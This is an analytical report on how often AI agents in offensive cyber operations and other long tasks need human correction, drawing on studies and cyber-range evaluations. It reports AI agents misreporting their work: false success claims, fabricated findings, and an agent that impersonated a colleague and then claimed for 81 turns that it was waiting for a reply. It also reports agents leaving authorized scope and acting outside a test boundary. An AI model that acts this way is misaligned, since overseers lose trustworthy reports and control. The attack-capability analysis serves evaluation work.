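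Of the first errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications, and 11% were misread or ignored observations. The rest came from faulty handoffs, tools, briefs and outside systems.

The paper retells a run from an earlier test in a simulated software company that shows how an early error can spread. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person who looked in at the end would have seen only that the agent was waiting.

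The researchers judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

An AI model did the annotation, and the paper reports no check of its labels by a second annotator, human or machine. None of the runs was an attack, but the timing is plausible for intrusions because their later phases also depend on the agent's early conclusions.

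### Which errors an agent notices

An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it. Approval points and refusals are obvious, and most technical faults are too, because a failed command usually returns an error message. A plan that isn't making progress also produces visible signs, such as the same failure several times in a row.

Other errors may leave no trace. An agent that has misunderstood its goal can carry out every step perfectly. Nothing signals that the agent has forgotten a fact, and an invented file name looks like any other entry in its notes until something tries to open the file. If the agent misreads its surroundings, the next command may fail and expose the mistake, or it may work on the wrong machine.

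Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. In 68 of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

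An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they repeated the same loop in another form.

These figures are weak evidence of how often agents repair their own errors, because the researchers studied only failed runs, which excludes any agent that caught its mistake and went on to succeed. Even so, some of the failed runs included self-correction. In 11 runs, the researchers placed the first error later than the step humans had labelled. In most of these, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents had repaired, and a different mistake caused the failure.

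Penetration-testing agents also have trouble learning from plain error messages. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 360 runs by three AI systems on practice targets with publicly known flaws. In 66.7% of the 291 failed runs, the system repeated an action or assumption that had already failed in the same run. The systems ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have overtaken.

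### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as an agent claiming to have finished a task when the actual state of the system doesn't match that claim. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that the refund has gone through, but the database has no record of one.

Any of the errors above can end in false success, where the agent wrongly treats the job as done, so the analyst should record false success separately from its cause. It is the most difficult outcome for the person in charge because the agent moves on or ends the task without asking for help, which it could do if it detected that it was stuck, and its report looks just like an accurate one.

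It is often unclear whether the agent has misjudged the situation. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical spaces, points out that an agent may report success simply because that is its default way of ending a task. Either way, the person who receives the report has to check it.

Advani studied 1,730 failures in simulated customer service. False success made up 45–48% of them in the airline and retail settings and 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani does not claim that the checking caused the difference, because only one setting allowed it. The rate also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length, whose reasoning tended to include arguments that the action must have worked.

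In a second set of tests, older models wrote code to operate everyday apps. When they failed a task and gave an explicit status report, they reported success 75.8% of the time. The rate was 88.2% on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest, so an easy task is no reason to trust the report.

AI judges could not reliably tell whether the work was done. Advani gave customer-service transcripts to five models, and the best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to take confident language as evidence of completion. Using another language model to check the work may therefore save less human time than it seems to.

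More recent models still do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families, sets of files to review. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as opened if they read a single line. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, they misled the user, either by claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the unopened files (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

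An agent can also make a false report after doing a lot of real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done. It had put the result in the wrong place, so the change the user requested was still missing. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the false claims in that study.

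The best evidence from attack tasks is an audit by Yu, Li and colleagues, in which systems claimed 132 successes but only 69 held up. In some of the others, the system had guessed the answer or taken an abnormal response from the target as proof. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.1 did not reliably help. Mistaken judgements of success fell from 32.1% to 6.7% of failed runs in one system, but rose from 80.9% to 89.6% in another.

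An operator who cannot tell true claims from false ones has to check them all. At five minutes each, checking 132 claims would take 11 hours, more than half of it spent confirming correct results. A log of corrections would show at most the 63 false claims, and would leave out the time spent checking the 69 true ones. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from Anthropic, reports that real attackers had the same problem: Claude overstated and fabricated findings, so they had to validate every result it claimed.

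### Judgement calls about value, risk and stealth

People also step in when the agent has made no mistake. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each spent eight hours testing a practice network with an AI agent, while 20 others worked without one. The researchers sorted the first group's 1,131 interventions by purpose, allowing more than one purpose for each.

| Purpose | Interventions | Share |
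|---|---|---|
| Steering the next step | 544 | 48.1% |
| Restricting or stopping the agent | 243 | 21.5% |
| Giving information | 196 | 17.3% |
| Approving an action | 193 | 17.1% |
| Pointing out an error | 40 | 3.5% |

In the remaining interventions, a person asked the agent to supply or verify something. Coders agreed on these purposes with a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the causes of failure in HORIZON, so it seems easier to identify what a person did than why an agent failed.

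The 3.5% figure probably understates human correction. Participants often steered the agent after it reported an obstacle, and some of that steering rescued work that would otherwise have stalled. The same AI, working alone in a single run, scored higher than the average participant who used it, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network, whereas 13 of the 20 participants with AI did. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agent's weaknesses included choosing where to go next.

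Restrictions on the agent made up 39.1% of the interventions that participants began themselves, but only 6.7% of those that responded to the agent. Many of these restrictions concerned scope, meaning which machines the tester had permission to touch. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI.

The researchers also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 85% said they would keep a person involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Of those, 65.5% gave control of risk and safety boundaries as a reason, ahead of checking results (53.5%) and making decisions about the attack (40.8%).

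These figures do not transfer directly to criminals, who have no authorized scope and no client to protect, but criminals have their own decisions to make. An agent may copy an entire database when only a few records are worth money. It may be about to disrupt a hospital when its operators want a ransom but not a national police investigation. It may also be running a greater risk of detection than they are willing to accept. An agent can make these decisions itself, but whether its operators let it depends on what they stand to lose and how much they trust it.

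Trust in agents may grow with use, as it did among users of Claude Code. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise tended to oversee agents less as their confidence in them grew.

Some judgement calls also include hidden corrections. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's diagram of the espionage campaign includes at least four steps where a person checks Claude's output or sends it back to work. Sending it back because something is wrong is a correction. Stealth failures are even harder to classify, because defenders who have spotted an intruder may keep quiet while they watch, so the operator and the agent may both treat a noisy step as a success.

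### Ranking the causes by evidence

The list below ranks the causes of human correction in attacks by how well public evidence supports each one, not by how often each occurs. It excludes approval points and judgement calls because they are not failures.

| Rank | Cause | Evidence from attacks and penetration tests | Evidence from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented results and other false successes | Nearly half of claimed successes failed an audit (*From Assistant to Agent*). Operators in a real campaign had to check the agent's claims (Anthropic). | Common in customer service, programming and file review |
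| 2 | Bad planning | Planning problems and repeated mistakes were common in failed tests. People often steered agents in authorized tests (*Beyond Automation*). | HORIZON found more of it in longer tasks |
| 3 | Misread surroundings | In 42.6% of failed runs, the system tied a known flaw to the wrong part of the target or otherwise misapplied it (*From Assistant to Agent*). | Present in all four HORIZON domains |
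| 4 | Lost facts | Forgetting caused 18% of failures in one set of tests (Deng and colleagues). | HORIZON found more of it in longer tasks |
| 5 | Misunderstood goal | Agents went out of scope in authorized tests, possibly for other reasons. | The clear cases come only from HORIZON |
| 6 | Refusal or technical block | No counts in these studies | The counts come only from question answering and file review |

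Only the first cause is supported by evidence from a real campaign, where it created extra work for people. The evidence for the next three comes mainly from tests that recorded failures but not repairs, so the need for a person is an inference. The survey of practitioners in *Beyond Automation* gives that inference some support. Of the 159 respondents who used AI, 39.6% listed poor handling of complex environments among their most frequent problems, and 37.1% listed misunderstandings of the environment or of the direction of attack.

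Bad planning could arguably rank first because it is so common in failed tests. *From Assistant to Agent* reports that the most frequent problem, seen in 80.8% of failed runs, was that the system recognized the right flaw in general terms but could not turn it into a working procedure. Under the classification procedure above, this is bad planning, as it would be under HORIZON, but others might call it a lack of skill. When the agent gets stuck, an attacker may also abandon the target instead of stepping in.

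Refusals rank last because we lack counts of them, and they may matter more than their rank suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three code reviews that Smyth and colleagues set, including a security audit, even though the work was defensive. *Beyond Automation* used an AI system chosen partly because its safety refusals seldom interrupted authorized tests. How often refusals stop an attacker depends on the provider's policy and the attacker's choice of model, so fewer refusals would not mean that agents had become more capable.

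## How errors add up over a long operation

How often a person has to step in to correct an agent's failures depends on both the agent and the length of the operation. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will very probably make at least one mistake over a few hundred steps.

### The simple model

Per-step reliability, p, is the probability that an agent completes one step of a task correctly. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets two steps in a row right with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Over n steps, its chance of success without help is p^n. For a 32-step operation, that is about 19% at p = 0.95 and 72% at p = 0.99.

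The agent succeeds half the time when p^n = 0.5, so the length of that operation is n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p). This is about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

When p is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten, which makes the length ten times greater. Requiring a higher chance of success makes it much shorter. At p = 0.999, an agent has an even chance of finishing a 693-step operation, but for a 99% chance, the operation can be only about 10 steps long.

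This arithmetic is illustrative, and the values of p do not describe any real agent. The model assumes that every step is necessary, that p is the same at every step, that an error at one step does not change the odds at the next, and that the agent never repairs an error. The last assumption is the easiest to relax.

### Adding self-correction

On average, an agent makes n(1 − p) errors in n steps. If it repairs a share c of them itself, the expected number of corrections a person has to make is n(1 − p)(1 − c). This assumes the person fixes each error before the next step, so the operation always runs to the end.

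| Per-step reliability | Success over 32 steps without any repairs | Corrections needed if the agent repairs no errors | Corrections needed if the agent repairs three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 97% | 0.032 | 0.008 |

If an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and repairs three quarters of its errors, its effective per-step reliability rises to 98.75%. Its chance of finishing 32 steps without human correction rises from 19% to 67%. About 27% of operations would need one correction, and about 6% would need two or more. Ten such operations would need about four corrections on average, but the operator could not tell in advance which operations would need them.

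A log of human corrections cannot show whether an agent makes few errors or repairs many, because both can leave people the same number to fix. The difference matters when the agent moves to a new setting, since c depends on whether that setting reveals its mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the testing organisation METR compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with failed runs by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much better and was less likely to repeat failed actions. But agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. A value of c measured on a practice network that returns plain error messages may therefore be too optimistic for a real network.

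### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's original set had 170 tasks, covering software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. If so, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life, h. The chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), which has the same form as p^n, with minutes in place of steps.

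The best model in METR's paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Under Ord's model, Claude would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. It would have a 98.8% chance of getting through any one minute, and at least a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds or less.

Ord found that this curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. He compared them by eye and called the results suggestive. The data already showed signs of a poor fit. A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured 15 minutes, and across the models it tested, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

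The model fitted people less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which does not follow from his formula.) Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but also that the higher rate may come from pooling people of different ability.

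Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. The curve's extra parameter, κ, is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that agents do better on long tasks than his earlier model implied, and worse on short ones.

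But the curve can fall even if an agent becomes no less likely to fail as it works, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and about 43% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate within each task stays constant, but it appears to drop from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes.

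Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed mathematically that a curve with κ below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Zhao also reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of the same task, which carry some of the missing information, and found no evidence of falling rates. For some leading models the results suggested rising rates, but only on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task.

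METR's data therefore support Ord's model as a rough summary of how success falls with task length, at least near the 50% horizon. They don't support the claim that failure is equally likely at every moment, and they are little use for predicting very high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well, each fitting better for seven AI models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's. An operator who wants to leave an agent alone and be nearly certain of the result needs the 99% figure.

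### Small gains in accuracy and much longer tasks

The simple model also implies that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula, which is the one above with any chosen success rate in place of 50%. By this formula, raising per-step reliability from 99.31% to 99.65% would barely change the score on a short test, but it would double the 50% length from 100 steps to 200.

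They then tested how well language models carry out a long task when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it received a word, which served as the plan, and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both started nearly perfect.

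Another version measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900. Both models would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, but GPT-5 could complete a task five times as long.

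### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also found that per-step accuracy fell as the task went on. They considered two explanations, the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes already in it. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in that history rose, accuracy fell in both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

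The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Instructing models to check their previous answers helped one family at first, until the extra text filled the available memory. It made almost no difference to the thinking models, which sometimes made mistakes while checking.

If agents self-condition, a person who fixes an early error also prevents some later ones, and a person who arrives late finds more to repair than n(1 − p) predicts. It is less clear how much this applies to current agents, most of which use reasoning models. The researchers read through failed agent runs on three more realistic tests and judged that 20–48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but they based this on written descriptions, not an experiment.

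Their main test is also artificial. It has only one correct path, and a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it still fails.

Models can also make more errors on the same early steps when the task is longer. Zhao gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, with the same first 24 steps. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers that the models had to read.

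Under the simple model, the chance of getting all 48 steps right should equal the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that. The experiment used small models doing sums, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about cyber agents. But the gap shows that measuring p on short exercises and multiplying it out over a long operation can be very misleading.

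### How later models compare

The models that Sinha and colleagues tested are more than a year old. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but their performance still declines with length. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which each event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code did about the same. GPT-6 Astra held up considerably better in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. Per-step reliability therefore depends partly on the software around a model, and it can improve without a new model.

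*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests the formula more directly. It analysed 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length and compared how well three shapes of decline fitted each of 36 combinations of model and task. A p^n-type curve fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

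So p^n is a reasonable first guess for how success falls with length, even though a good fit does not prove that the errors are independent. Sharp drops in success are a bigger problem for forecasting, and Wang and colleagues saw similar ones in HORIZON. If an agent's limit is 60 steps, it may score nearly perfectly on tests of 20 and 40 steps, and an analyst who extrapolates from those scores will expect far too little human correction at 80. The need for correction can also fall unexpectedly and all at once when a new model raises that limit past the length of a typical intrusion.

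### Smooth runs and collapses

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,547 papers on agents doing long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* (2026). They conclude that independent errors are a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. Some of the surveyed studies found that failures cluster at a particular stage, or that agents show warning signs before they fail. If the chance of success doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer, they think runs probably either go well or go badly wrong, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

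Clustering changes the amount of human work even if the average number of errors stays the same. Consider two hypothetical agents that each average 1.6 errors per operation. Agent A makes its errors independently over 32 steps, so 19% of its operations are free of errors. Agent B makes no errors in 80% of its operations and eight in each of the rest. Agent B needs correction in far fewer operations, but when it does, a person has eight errors to fix. These may take less time to fix than eight unrelated errors if they all came from one false belief.

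One of the survey's main examples is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each task is easy, but most runs lasted five to ten hours and used around 25 million tokens (the small units of text that models process).

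Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it made money in only three of its five runs, and its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In its shortest run, the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and could not stock the machine. It decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the matter to the FBI.

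Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's working memory filled up. In the failed Sonnet run, the trouble started with an ordinary mistake about a delivery. A person could have fixed it in a minute that day, but the simulation didn't include one.

Five runs per model show that results varied enormously, but they are too few to establish that the results fall into two distinct groups. The models tested are also old. By February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the test, said the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. Claude Opus 4.6 had just set a record of $8,017 on a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. In August, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a contest against two other models, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated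 vending competition* (2026).

These agents still do much worse than a skilled person could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. An agent can evidently stay on task for the simulated year and still choose poorly, in which case it would need guidance more than rescue. The headline score is also an average of five runs, so readers can't tell from it how bad the worst run was, and that run is the most likely to need a person.

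### Trying again instead of correcting

If an agent fails, its operator can also discard the attempt and start another, and the log would show no corrections. An agent with a 19% chance of completing a 32-step operation without help would need about five attempts on average to succeed once. Eleven attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success.

Restarting after an error works much less well for longer operations. At p = 0.95, a 100-step operation needs 5 corrections on average if a person repairs each error. Without repairs, each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, so the agent would need about 169 attempts on average. The number of corrections grows in proportion to the length of the operation, while the number of attempts grows exponentially. Cheap computing can therefore replace much of the human work on short intrusions, but not on long ones unless the agent becomes more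 reliable or can resume from where it failed.

This arithmetic also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task usually aren't. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of one task by one agent all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If an agent with a 50% success rate always solves the same half of the tasks, retrying doesn't help. With independent attempts, the same agent would succeed at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. Real agents fall between these extremes, so a person may still have to do whatever the agent keeps getting wrong.

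An attacker who is free to switch targets can work around this without correcting the agent. At a 19% success rate, attacking 100 different targets would produce about 19 intrusions. But against a single organisation, each failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

Fresh attempts also take some human time. A person or an automated check has to identify which ones succeeded, and agents' own reports of success are unreliable. Even so, an operator may stop correcting an agent simply because new attempts now cost little. Analysts who see corrections fall should therefore check how many attempts each success took before concluding that the agent has become more reliable.

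## What tests without human help show

The formulas above predict how often an agent will need human help. Researchers can also test this by running an agent without help on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for safe testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has published a series of such results since April 2026.

### Reading an unaided run

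If the agent completes the range, that run needed no human correction. The agent may have made many mistakes, but it fixed them or succeeded despite them. People chose its goal, tools and starting position before the run and did not intervene after that.

A stalled run is harder to interpret. The agent might have needed a correction, a larger computing budget or a second try. If it stopped at step 18 of 32, one remark from a person might have let it finish, or it might have stalled again at step 20. The run contains no information about the last 14 steps. The agent's first error may also have come well before step 18.

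When an agent stalls in these tests, it is also unclear what kind of person could have helped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the agent could have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix errors they caused. An agent that lacks a skill needs help from a specialist, while somebody who has read the agent's notes might be enough if it has lost track of its plan.

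### Results on the first two ranges

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and faces no defenders.

| Range | Model | Reported | Completed runs |
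|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

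No model had finished either range before April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The newer version in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* was a later checkpoint of the same model, so the need for correction can change without a new product name.

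The April version had also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which test one skill at a time, but it completed the range in only 3 of 10 attempts. A model can therefore do well on separate skills and still often fail when it has to combine them.

Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap as large as 3 versus 6 more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement was real.

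In April the model had stalled on that range's ordinary IT sections, before reaching the industrial equipment. It would first have needed help from someone with general IT skills, and the result does not show whether it would then have needed an industrial specialist.

The formula for equal steps gives a rough idea of when help would have been useful. If every step of The Last Ones were equally reliable, 3 completions in 10 would imply a per-step reliability of about 96.3%, and the seven unfinished runs would have averaged about 12 steps. They actually averaged about 18, based on the average of 22 across all ten runs.

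Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the same pattern. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the model significantly weaker than the leading ones. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average. Its nine unfinished runs therefore averaged about 15 steps, while the formula predicts 10.

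The likely reason is that the later steps are harder. According to TechInformed, they require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An operator on call would probably have had more to do late in the run and needed more expertise to do it.

By July, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed 6 and 7 runs in 10. Human correction could still have helped on the range, but most of the work no longer required it.

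### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many good security practices. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the models to find. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure covers only the runs that finished, so its success rate over all attempts may be lower. AISI has not yet published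 Zero Energy results for other companies' models.

A perfect score on 12 runs doesn't show that an agent never needs help. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 12. The result is strong evidence against frequent failures, but the agent could still need help in one run in a hundred, or even one in ten.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is relevant to correction because an operator would otherwise have had to repair the broken tools.

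GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt. But in the summer it had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. How much correction a model needs therefore depends heavily on the network.

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had no successful attacks against fully hardened targets in Irregular's own tests. AISI and Irregular used different targets, and Zero Energy, though described as hardened, had gaps that a careful company might have closed. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in a simulated network, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the range's network set-up also let the models start from a better position than AISI had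 intended and skip an early part of the attack.

People may still watch a test in which they give the agent no help. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the summer after agents acted outside the boundary of a range test, an incident that OpenAI (2026) also described. AISI has since added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

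### What a larger computing budget changes

An agent can fail a test because it runs out of tokens while it could still make progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared models' performance across a wide range of token budgets, up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 hacking puzzles and up to 100 million for each attempt at The Last Ones. Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models generally scored higher when given large budgets.

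AISI has six self-contained cyber tasks that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours each. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The agent needed more tokens for the sixth task, but an analyst who saw only the limited runs might have concluded that it needed a person's help.

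The extra tokens give an agent time to follow a wrong idea, see that it has failed and try something else. A person watching might have redirected it an hour earlier. More computing can therefore replace a human correction even though the model is just as likely to make the original mistake. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets, and estimates of how much human correction agents need should follow the same rule. If last year's agent had 10 million tokens and this year's has 100 million, a fall in stalled runs reflects both the better model and the bigger budget.

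Using more tokens does not always get a model past an obstacle. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 of the cyber range The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model AISI compared. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled with most of the range left to complete.

Whether an operator pays for tokens or for a person depends on the price. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. If a skilled person costs $100 an hour (an assumption for illustration), a ten-minute correction costs about $17, much less than another full run. But an operator with many agents and few experts may still pay for the second run if nobody is available to make the correction.

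GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Neither model needed correction in its completed runs, so counting corrections would show no progress between them. But faster, cheaper runs matter to an attacker who wants to run many operations or finish one before somebody notices.

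### Which way the limits bias the estimate

Every cyber range simplifies the attacker's job, and most of the simplifications make agents look less dependent on people than they would be in a real attack. The table shows the likely direction of each bias, though not every row applies to every range.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the estimate of human correction |
|---|---|
| The agent starts with access to the network. | Too low, because the test leaves out any help the agent would need to get in. |
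| The builders included a route to the goal. | Too low, because persistence always has a chance of paying off. |
| Nobody detects or responds to the attack. | Too low, because the agent's access and information stay valid. |
| Noisy actions carry no penalty. | Too low, because careless work never gets the agent caught. |
| The goal is narrow and known in advance. | Too low, because a vague goal gives an agent more to misunderstand. The test also leaves out direction. |
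| The test software tells the agent when it has succeeded. | Too low, because nobody has to check a false claim of success. |
| The testers switch off the model's safeguards. | Too low for an attacker whose model has working safeguards. |
| The token budget is limited. | Too high, because some stalled runs would have recovered. |
| The agent runs on simple supporting software. | Too high, if better software would have prevented errors or repaired them. |
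| The network is small and tidy. | Unclear. A real network may confuse the agent more, but may also contain more weaknesses. |

In the data from The Last Ones that McFadyen and colleagues used, the software signaled to the models whether they had completed the task, but gave no signals about partial progress. Real targets don't send such signals, so an operator would have to check the final result even after a run that would count as fully unaided on the range.

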